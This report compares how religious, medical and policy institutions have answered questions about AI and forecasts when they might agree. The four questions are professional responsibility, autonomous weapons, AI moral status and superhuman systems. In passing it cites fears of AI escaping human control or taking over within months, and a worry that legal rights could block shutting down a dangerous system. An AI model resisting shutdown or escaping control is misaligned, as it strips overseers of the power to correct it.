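Many institutions published their principles before ChatGPT existed. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, issued twelve articles on AI, which more than sixty evangelical leaders signed. Two months later the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved a responsum by the American rabbi Daniel Nevins, *Artificial Intelligence, Moral Machines and Halakhah* (2019). Nevins remarked that earlier scholars of Jewish law had mentioned AI but had not analysed the field. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Augmented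 Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) followed in October. The Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics came in February 2020, and UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

Southern Baptists have claimed, with some justification, to have issued the first religious statement on AI. *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), an ERLC guide for churches, calls the 2019 articles the first faith-based statement on AI ethics, which may be true by a margin of two months. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* says the 2023 resolution made the Convention the first national denomination with a definitive statement, but Nevins's responsum had by then been an official position of Conservative Judaism for four years.

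The Vatican and the Fiqh Academy had also ruled on heritable genetic changes before anyone edited an embryo, but those rulings forbade a particular act. Most of the early AI texts gave developers general principles of transparency, fairness and responsibility, without specifying what these would require. UNESCO's Recommendation is a partial exception, because its member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that governments should not make AI systems legal persons. The Recommendation is not binding, and several governments that endorsed it run surveillance programmes of the kind they agreed to rule out.

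### From the Rome Call to an encyclical

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. They committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM sell AI and signed on the first day, which suggests that the text would have restricted them little. The Academy is only an advisory body, so the Rome Call does not count as a position of the Holy See.

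In January 2023 Muslim and Jewish leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican. They included Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The Rabbinate's commission for interfaith relations helped to organise a larger signing in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Chief Rabbinate seems to have come no closer than this to a position on AI, and its council appears to have issued no ruling on any of the four questions.

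In his message for the World Day of Peace, dated 8 December 2023, Pope Francis asked governments for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. In June 2024 he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he argued mainly for human control over AI.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a long doctrinal note, followed on 28 January 2025. Two Vatican departments, for doctrine and for culture and education, wrote it, and Francis approved it and ordered its publication. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, emotions, relationships and a desire for truth, while an AI system performs tasks. Treating the two as equivalent because their output looks alike means judging intelligence by performance, and the departments feared that people would then value each other by performance too, which would harm the unborn, the unconscious and the old. They also wanted decisions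 about AI made at every level of society, not only by national governments.

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 letter on workers and capital, and the new pope thought the Church now faced another such revolution. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released it ten days later.

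A commentary on the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published under the same title, calls the encyclical's greater authority a substantive advance on *Antiqua et Nova* and adds that Leo XIV did not treat AI as an appendix to Catholic social teaching. No pope devoted an encyclical to transplantation, brain death, IVF, cloning or gene editing. The Vatican took thirty-one years to move from Pius XII's one sentence on IVF to the full argument of *Donum Vitae*, and a little over six years to move from the Rome Call to an encyclical on AI.

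Where the encyclical and *Antiqua et Nova* differ, Catholics must follow the encyclical. But the Holy See's first answers date from the earlier texts.

### Who is responsible when professionals use AI

The Southern Baptists were the first to take a position, six and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, adopted in June 2023, affirmed that humans alone "bear the moral responsibility" for developing and using these technologies. This statement is in the preamble, not in the resolutions themselves. It rules out blaming the machine, but does not help anyone decide whether the programmer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible.

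The Convention's agencies have been more practical. ERLC's 2025 guide discusses cases that pastors bring to the agency. In one, a pastor has AI draft his sermons and edits them lightly. ERLC's researchers called it generally unwise and unethical to let AI tools replace the work of preparing a message, because studying the text is supposed to change the preacher. They accepted AI as one aid among many once he has done his own research. In another case, a seminary student relies on AI summaries of his reading, and the researchers said he cannot honestly claim to have read the books.

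In June 2026 the Convention's publishing house, Lifeway Christian Resources, issued a further text for ministers, the *Brentwood Statement* (2026). The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) cites a survey in which about six in ten Protestant churchgoers worried about AI's influence on Christianity. None of the eleven drafts in the Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) for that month's meeting was about AI itself. The closest, on the physically gathered church, would have had messengers affirm that digital tools cannot replace pastors or administer baptism. So the most detailed Southern Baptist answers come from agencies, and the messengers have never voted on them.

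Two departments of the Holy See issued *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. It places ultimate responsibility on the people who make decisions with AI and calls for someone to be accountable at each stage. It states categorically that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with a human being.

The World Medical Association has the most detailed position on AI of any institution on the panel. In October 2025 its General Assembly, meeting in Porto, replaced its 2019 statement with the *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). Under the new statement's "physician-in-the-loop" rule, a licensed doctor must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care and must keep final authority over them. Final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician".

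If an approved AI tool reads a scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and the patient turns out to have cancer, the physician-in-the-loop rule makes the doctor responsible for the diagnosis. But in a later paragraph the Association asks for legal liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role in designing, deploying and using the tool, so that it does not fall on one party by default. The two positions are compatible if the first is about professional duty and the second about who pays. A court would still have to work out the shares, and the Association gives no guidance on cases where the doctor overrules a tool that was right.

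The Association also accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, provided a human remains accountable. This is hard to reconcile with having a doctor review every output beforehand. The conflict will grow as the tools improve, because a doctor who checks thousands of mostly correct results adds less and less. The Association seems to recognise part of the problem, since it wants doctors to keep practising the skills they delegate so that they can still work when a system fails. It also gives patients a right to refuse AI and ask for a human assessment, but only "where feasible".

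A year later, in Rotterdam, the World Medical Association (2026) extended responsibility to companies that run chatbots and social media platforms. In a statement on false health information, it gave them a significant share of the duty to identify, limit or remove false medical claims. It also asked national health authorities to press platforms to disclose when AI has generated content.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy issued *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at a session in Doha in May, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The resolution permits developing and using AI by default, on six conditions. AI's purpose and results must be lawful, it must bring benefit and prevent harm, it must not insult religion, it must protect information and rights, it must not threaten security, and its users must be honest and transparent. None of the conditions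 assigns responsibility for mistakes.

The jurists reviewed the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), issued by ICESCO, an Islamic counterpart of UNESCO. Fifty-three ICESCO member countries had approved the charter that March. ICESCO reports that the session highlighted it as a moral compass for AI, but the resolution records only that the jurists reviewed it.

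Three of the six bodies therefore agree that a human being must answer for what AI does when a professional uses it, which is one short of consensus. Of the other three, the Fiqh Academy did not address the point, the Chief Rabbinate has said nothing, and the federal commission does not exist. Outside the panel, agreement is nearly universal. UNESCO's member states held in 2021 that people or existing legal entities must always bear responsibility. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had already taken the same position on algorithms in general, holding that organisations remain accountable for automated decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how the system reached them.

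Lawyers have come closest to rules specific enough to settle particular cases, probably because judges forced them to. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512. Under it, lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output as closely as the task requires. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that learns from what users type. If they bill by the hour, they can charge only for the hours they worked, even if AI has done in ten minutes what used to take a day.

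The American Medical Association has had a policy on AI since 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the association's delegates voted in 2026 to oppose autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physicians. Doctors have an obvious interest in not being replaced, but they could still be right about safety.

Rabbis have mostly faced a different professional question, whether AI can do the work of a rabbi. In July 2023, twenty-five rabbis, including heads of prominent yeshivas, called for a ban on AI chatbots because they could expose Jews to heresy (Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023)). Others accept that people already use these tools. Mann (2026), in *AI for Halacha*, answered a reader who asked how far to trust AI on practical questions of Jewish law, and described as futuristic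 the possibility that machines might one day surpass humans in remembering and applying the law. Rimon, in *כללים לשימוש בבינה מלאכותית* (rules for using AI), based his guidance for Israel's Education Ministry on the view that God made a world that develops, and that the same tool can build or destroy. These are the opinions of individual rabbis, as the early rulings on IVF were.

### The missing American commission

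The United States has had no federal bioethics commission since 2017. Several bodies have taken over parts of the work. Congress created a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, whose first members joined in 2022, but its remit covered research, competitiveness and the workforce as well as ethics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The National Academy of Medicine, a private body that often advises the government, has written a code of conduct for AI in health care. The Defense Department sets its own rules for autonomous weapons.

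None of these bodies has the old commissions' task of hearing testimony from philosophers and churches as well as engineers, then telling the public what it thinks is right. No president has asked any of them for a quick answer on AI, as Bill Clinton asked a commission for one on cloning.

In October 2020 the president of the German parliament asked the German Ethics Council, a standing body, for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. The council published it in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. The council judged uses of AI in medicine, schools, public debate and government offices by whether they extend or diminish what people can do and decide. It concluded that AI must not replace human beings and cannot bear responsibility. In 2019 France set up a pilot committee on digital ethics, attached to its national bioethics committee. By early 2023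 the pilot committee had issued opinions on chatbots and on AI in medical diagnosis.

### Machines that decide to kill

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The Holy See's diplomats had been arguing against such weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. The Holy See's waiting time is zero if their statements count as a formal position, and about a year and a half if only a pope's words count, because Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." *Antiqua et Nova* repeated that sentence and his call to ban the use of these weapons.

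Suppose a commander sends out a drone with orders to destroy any tank inside a marked area for the next hour, and it finds one and fires. Francis's sentence seems to forbid this, since the machine picked the crew who died. The evangelical articles of 2019 could permit it. As the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Christian group unveils manifesto* (2019) quotes them, lethal action with AI "must employ human oversight or review", and the people who deploy the system bear full moral responsibility. The commander oversaw the mission, and a review can take place afterwards. ERLC also reports that the signatories denied that anyone can delegate "moral culpability in war" to AI, which settles who is to blame but not whether to launch.

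Nevins took a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to his own summary, he concluded that autonomous machines can help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. UNESCO's member states wrote that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, a wording that allows exceptions.

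The rest of the panel has no position on autonomous weapons. The Southern Baptist messengers did not mention weapons in 2023. The Fiqh Academy's conditions on security and harm do not mention them either. The conditions would apply to a weapon, but a government would always argue that its own weapons protect security. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Weapons of Warfare and Their Relation to Life and Health* (1996, last revised in 2016) condemns conventional, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that can cause immense suffering. A drone with an ordinary warhead is presumably a conventional weapon, whether a soldier or a computer aims it. In 2019 health professionals tried to fill the gap with an open letter on lethal autonomous weapons, which had 276 signatures according to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019). They could cite the Association's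 opposition to nuclear, chemical and biological arms, but it had no policy on autonomous ones.

The closest thing the United States had to a commission on autonomous weapons was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In March 2021 it opposed a global ban on these weapons, the opposite of the Holy See's position. It argued that properly tested systems can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. It made an exception for nuclear weapons, which it thought only humans should be able to launch.

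Governments have agreed on AI mainly by leaving out its military uses. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote, and more than 120 countries joined the United States in sponsoring it (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution covers only non-military AI. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) summarises their replies on definitions, risks, benefits and next steps, "without prejudice to their individual positions".

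The one clear agreement between rivals is narrow. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the 14-day rule, this is a clear limit that required the people who set it to give up very little, since neither government was proposing to hand that decision to AI.

### Whether an AI could have moral status

Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can answer for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Nearly all the institutions have denied that AI is an agent. This is easily mistaken for a denial that anyone could wrong an AI, which would need a separate argument.

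*Antiqua et Nova* gives the fullest treatment of AI. The two departments held that a human being is a moral agent and a machine is not, and that no AI can feel empathy, however well it imitates the signs. They considered it wrong to present an AI as a person. They did not discuss what people would owe to a machine that could suffer, presumably because they thought no machine could.

The evangelical articles reject human worth for machines more bluntly. ERLC quotes the signatories' denial that AI will ever have "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers". Strictly, this excludes only equal worth, and most Christians think that a dog is not a person's equal but that torturing a dog is still wrong. In 2023 the Southern Baptist messengers likewise based human value on being made in God's image, not on what people can do. On that view a machine could not gain human dignity by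 becoming more capable. But the argument concerns what makes humans special, and a Southern Baptist could still think that a sentient machine had lesser claims of its own.

Nevins held that the boundary between human and artificial life matters and that people must maintain it. In the notes to his responsum, he refers to the biocentric position, which ties moral standing to biological life, and to the Jewish studies scholar Nadav Berman Shifman, who stresses that people sense the world through the body. That emphasis on the body would exclude today's chatbots, which have none, but a robot with sensors is a less clear case.

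The Fiqh Academy came closest to admitting that the matter is open. It recommended a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality. This is a narrower idea than moral status, because states grant it to companies so that they can own property and pay damages, and nobody thinks a company can feel pain. UNESCO's member states had already rejected it for AI in 2021 because they were concerned that firms could use it to escape liability. Further study is a normal first step for the Academy's jurists, who have no position yet.

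The World Medical Association and the Chief Rabbinate have not addressed the moral status of AI. Among computing societies, the engineers' association IEEE recommended in its 2019 guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, that AI not have rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future". That resembles the "not yet" position in the gene editing debate, and IEEE was unusual in implying that the answer might change.

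At most one body on the panel, the Holy See, has answered the question, and *Antiqua et Nova* answers it mostly by implication. No institution has told an AI company what to do if the company found good evidence that one of its systems could suffer.

### Whether to build systems more capable than humans

The institutions have said least about superintelligence. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the two Vatican departments reported that some researchers hope for a superintelligence that would exceed human intellect and that others fear it would eclipse the human person, but they did not say whether anyone should build it. In the section on war, they wrote that fears of AI threatening the survival of humanity deserved serious attention.

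In 2023 the Southern Baptists wrote that AI would "even surpass human ability in particular ways", and they wanted Christians to avoid both uncritical embrace and fearful rejection. They called on leaders in industry and government to develop AI with the utmost care, which assumes that development will continue. They also affirmed that no technology could usurp God's sovereignty. This might give believers a reason not to fear superintelligence, but it doesn't help them judge whether building it is right.

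The Fiqh Academy's resolution more clearly implies that building a superhuman system would be permissible if it met the six conditions, since developing AI is permissible by default. One condition is that the system must not threaten individuals, society or national security. Jurists would have to forbid such a system if they believed it might escape human control, but could allow it if they trusted its makers. The decision therefore depends on expert judgment of how dangerous the system is, and experts disagree about that.

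The World Medical Association has addressed only medicine, and UNESCO's Recommendation has no rule on the question. Five of the six bodies have not answered it, so the Holy See's teaching alone could not amount to a consensus.

Individuals have been more outspoken. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and no laboratory did. In October 2025 it published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI. The two conditions are almost the same as those the organisers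 of the 2015 summit set for heritable gene editing, but the superintelligence statement has only the authority of its signatories, whereas the national academies of three countries backed the 2015 conditions.

Some religious leaders have also given their own views. Goldschmidt wrote *The creeping dangers of AI* as president of the Conference of European Rabbis. He welcomed governments' growing urgency about regulation but still advised readers to trust that the world develops for the good.

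### AI and the earlier technologies at four years old

Four years after the first successful kidney transplant, one of the panel's six bodies had taken a position on donation from the dead. One had a position on brain death four years after the Harvard report, and two had a position on IVF for married couples four years after Louise Brown's birth. At the same four-year point, five had a position on cloning a child and three had a position on heritable editing. On AI, three have answered the question about professional responsibility, one has answered the question about killing, and at most one has answered either of the other two questions.

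On responsibility, AI is therefore level with gene editing and ahead of the three older technologies, though part of that lead exists only because two of the six bodies were founded late. On the other three questions, AI looks more like organ transplantation or brain death in their early years. However, institutions now have far more practice at responding to new technologies, and far more of their members already use AI.

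The quick answers on cloning and gene editing were prohibitions, but every body on the panel that has taken a position on AI in general has accepted it with conditions. In this respect AI resembles IVF and transplantation, which patients wanted, and the Fiqh Academy's ruling that AI is permissible by default has the same form as its rulings on those two. The exception is the Holy See's rejection of machines that choose to kill, where the people affected are the targets and have no reason to ask for the technology.

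## What the record predicts for advanced AI

Reference-class forecasting starts from how often and how fast similar things happened in the past, then adjusts for what is unusual about the current case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, liked to explain it with a textbook he helped write. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member then admitted that about 40% of the comparable teams he knew had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

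The reference class for AI is the panel's thirty cases, one for each pairing of the six bodies and five technologies. The sample is small and an imperfect match for AI, but it is a better basis for prediction than how urgent the questions seem.

### The starting estimate

Consensus can form from first positions, so the forecast uses the waiting-time curve for first positions. For AI, the wait began in November 2022, four years ago. Four years after their triggers, eighteen of the thirty cases still had no position. Of those eighteen, one had taken a position by 8.1 years (the end of 2030 for AI), four by 13.1 years (the end of 2035) and six by 23.1 years (the end of 2045). After the Kaplan-Meier correction for two cases whose observation ended early, a body that has taken no position after four years has a 6% chance of taking one by the end of 2030, 23% by the end of 2035 and 36% by the end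 of 2045.

The first and last of these figures are uncertain. Another body answered at 8.2 years, only weeks past the cut-off, so 6% is probably too low. The 2045 figure would rise from 36% to 62% if the count for organs started with the first heart transplant, but the 2035 figure would not change.

Consensus requires four of the six bodies to agree. On responsibility for professional use, three already agree, so one more would be enough. If each of the other three has a 23% chance of answering by 2035, the chance that none does is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of consensus. On machines that kill, only the Holy See has answered, so at least three of the other five would have to join it. If each has the same 23% chance, the chance of consensus is 8%.

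This calculation treats the bodies as independent, but they often move together, so it underestimates the chance that several will answer at once. It also assumes that every new answer will match the existing ones, so it overestimates the chance of agreement. The table gives the results, followed by estimates adjusted for the causes of fast and slow settlement. The adjusted estimates are this report's own judgments, and they assume that the six bodies will keep working much as they do now.

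| Question | Answer forecast | Bodies giving it now | Starting estimate for 2030, 2035, 2045 | Adjusted estimate for 2030, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional use | A human being must answer for the result | 3 | 16%, 54%, 74% | 50%, 75%, 85% |
| Killing | No machine may choose to kill | 1 | under 1%, 8%, 25% | 3%, 12%, 25% |
| Moral status | No AI system has it | 1 | under 1%, 8%, 25% | 2%, 8%, 15% |
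| Superhuman AI | Nobody may build it yet | 0 | under 1%, 3%, 13% | 5%, 12%, 20% |

### Responsibility for professional use

The best-supported cause of a fast answer is that people need one before they can act. Doctors, lawyers and pastors are already using AI and asking what they may do with it. Older doctrine is also consistent across every tradition on the panel, since none has ever blamed a tool for its user's mistake.

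The Fiqh Academy is the most likely fourth body. It answered all five of the earlier questions, and it often returns to subjects it left unfinished. Its jurists have already asked for a study of legal personality for AI, which will almost certainly have to address who pays when a system does harm. A reasonable guess is a 40% chance that it rules on responsibility by the end of 2030. A new federal commission could answer within months if a president asked it to, but someone would have to appoint it first, and the next presidential term doesn't begin until January 2029. Its estimated chance is 12%. The Chief Rabbinate was silent on three of the five earlier technologies, and its estimated chance is 5%. The 50% in the table is the chance that at least one of the three rules by then.

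The agreement will probably outlast some of the rules built on it. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule is the most likely to change. As tools become more accurate than doctors, hospitals short of staff will press for a looser rule. The Association must review its 2025 statement by October 2035, and there is about a 65% chance that it will materially change the rule by then. If it does, the position will have failed the ten-year test, as the Association's first resolution on cloning did.

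### Machines that choose to kill

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

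The convention works by consensus, so a few states could stop the rest. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the delegates settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The United States preferred voluntary norms.

The United Nations talks on cloning went much the same way, ending after four years in a declaration that each government could interpret as it liked. This convention has perhaps a 10% chance of producing a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028. Supporters could also write a treaty outside it, as governments did with landmines in 1997, but the states that make the most advanced weapons might well stay out.

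The drafting gives religious bodies and medical associations a reason to speak, so the adjusted estimates for 2030 and 2035 are higher than the starting ones. But some answers would differ from the Holy See's. The evangelical articles of 2019 accept lethal AI under human oversight or review, and Southern Baptist messengers would probably follow them. A new federal commission would have to take into account the 2021 security commission's rejection of a ban. The Chief Rabbinate would be ruling on weapons its country's army may use.

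The most likely outcome is therefore stable disagreement between those who forbid these weapons and those who allow them under supervision. The panel is about twice as likely to agree on a looser phrase, such as "meaningful human control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross favours. A commander could not tell from that phrase whether he may send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in the next hour.

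### Whether an AI could have moral status

The Holy See has now taken a position on whether AI systems have experiences. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, section 99 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* states that they do not undergo experiences or feel joy or pain, and that they imitate language without understanding it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was less sure at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican, where he said his team keeps finding internal states in its models that function like joy, fear and grief.

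Some Catholic philosophers think the Church's own doctrine leaves more room for machines with souls. Brian Cutter of Notre Dame argues that if humans have immaterial souls, a sufficiently human-like machine could be a fitting recipient for one. Bálint Békefi replies that acting like a human is not enough, and that because people know how engineers build these systems, mimicry is a better explanation for the likeness. A similar argument over IVF between spouses has continued since the 1980s without changing the Vatican's position, so this one probably won't change it soon either.

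The Southern Baptists and the Fiqh Academy would probably also deny that AI has moral status, which would bring the total to three bodies, but a fourth is hard to identify. The World Medical Association has little reason to take a position, because no patient's care depends on it. A federal commission would probably split, as George W. Bush's council did over cloned embryos.

More evidence may not settle whether an AI is conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no empirical test can show by itself that an AI experienced something, so the claim will always be open to dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the possibility of conscious machines seriously, also concludes that none of the available tests can settle the matter. Embryology had the same limits. It helped Warnock's committee choose a cut-off but did not persuade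 anybody who thought an embryo was already a person.

Scholars have discussed AI rights for a long time without any institution taking up the question. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who warned in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem faster than anyone expected. Academic interest has grown steeply in recent years, but the record suggests that institutions respond more to a doctor or judge who urgently needs a ruling.

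#### What experts and the public expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts from 67 specialists surveyed in early 2025. It defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare roughly like a human's or greater. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

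The specialists then made forecasts for ten years after the first digital mind, assuming it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. They expected 60% of citizens to believe that digital minds existed, 50% to support protecting them from harm and 30% to support civil rights for them. They gave a 37.5% chance that such rights would be among the five most contentious issues in American politics. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. But they also cite a broader survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median respondent in each group thought there was an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

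The public is already divided over whether AI can be sentient. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a US survey in which one adult in five believed that some AI systems are sentient now, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of both practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can or will think or be conscious. Only 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI would ever need protections like human rights.

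Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine that all the relevant experts considered certain very human-like AI systems definitely conscious. Most respondents still doubted that the systems would have much subjective experience. If people respond this way to a real expert consensus, a scientific breakthrough would change institutions' positions less than one might hope.

The opposition is also broader than it was over embryos, where it was largely religious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster*, on grounds of neuroscience, philosophy and law, that granting personhood to today's leading AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio worries that legal rights could stop people from shutting down a dangerous system (Digital Minds Newsletter, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, 2026). By contrast, the philosophers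 Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think people should accept a duty of moral consideration toward AI by 2030, because there is already a non-negligible chance that some AI will be conscious.

There is about a 60% chance that by 2045 two normative institutions, counting those outside the panel, will hold settled and opposite positions on this, which would require both to take their positions by 2035. A compromise about conduct could come sooner. Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that public deliberation can produce an overlapping consensus on how to treat AI, even among people who never agree on whether it is conscious. The 14-day rule was a compromise of this kind among people who already accepted some embryo research. A rule against gratuitous cruelty to AI systems would be a very small burden, and Naaman and Pasquale note that Anthropic has already banned abusive behaviour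 towards its models.

### Whether to build systems more capable than humans

Building a superhuman system resembles cloning in that nobody yet depends on it, so an institution could oppose it without condemning any user. Institutions reached prohibitions of this kind faster than any other position in the record. Yet the panel has said almost nothing about superhuman systems, probably because nobody in authority has asked and no old doctrine covers the case.

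Some AI developers have begun to ask for a way to slow the technology's development. The June 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development through a global mechanism that outsiders can verify. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI backed an international body that could slow development "when needed". Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity because it made the proposal days after filing confidentially to go public, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a coordinated slowdown "literally impossible".

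If the panel answers, it will probably say "not yet", as most of these bodies did about heritable genome editing. The adjusted estimate for 2030 is well above the starting one because a serious accident or a president's request could prompt several statements within months, as the cloning of Dolly the sheep did.

That chance shrinks after the first superhuman systems go on sale, because their users would then have something to lose and institutions would be deciding what to permit instead of what to forbid. In the record, permissions took far longer to settle than prohibitions, so the estimate rises little between 2035 and 2045.

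### When advanced AI arrives

Two recent forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are more than twenty years apart. The earlier one is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

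Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the other forecast, which comes from a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that an AI on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date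 was 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Both tests are slightly stricter than the definition of advanced AI used here, so advanced AI should arrive a little before either date. The Institute also asked when its panellists would agree that such AI existed, which may be some time after it arrives.

If advanced AI arrives around the end of 2027, the panel will probably have no consensus on any of the four questions. The chance that it agrees on responsibility reaches 50% three years later. If advanced AI arrives in 2050 instead, the panel will probably have agreed on responsibility about twenty years earlier. On present estimates, the chance of consensus on the other three questions is still below 50% in 2045, eighteen years after the earlier arrival date and five years before the later one.

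Settled positions come later still. The curve's median wait of 12.9 years would end in the autumn of 2035, about eight years after advanced AI arrives on the early forecast and about fifteen years before it arrives on the late one. Bodies that are silent now will probably take longer. In the record, bodies without a position after four years had a median total wait of 32 years, which for AI would mean about 2055, or 2043 if organ transplantation is counted from 1967.

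The early forecast deserves more weight because it uses newer evidence. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, six months before the METR estimate. The panel's experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, during the survey, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with tasks of 3.1 hours.

But the early forecast has also changed a great deal in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. By November their group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve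 months. If that happened, a forecast of what churches and medical associations will say in 2045 would be useless.

### Objections to the comparison

The five cases were medical procedures or close to it. A transplant has a donor, a surgeon and a date, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that is spreading into nearly every activity at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact will be comparable to electricity's, and a further 35% that it will be greater. Institutions answer questions about specific uses of such a technology. No church has a position on electricity, but rabbis did rule on whether Jews may switch on a light on the Sabbath. AI raises similarly specific questions about responsibility for a diagnosis and about drone strikes.

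The objection does weaken the forecast for superhuman AI, because none of the five technologies is an obvious equivalent. Nuclear weapons might be a better comparison, and they suggest a longer wait. John Paul II still accepted nuclear deterrence under conditions in 1982, and no pope condemned the mere possession of the weapons until Francis did in 2017, seventy-two years after Hiroshima.

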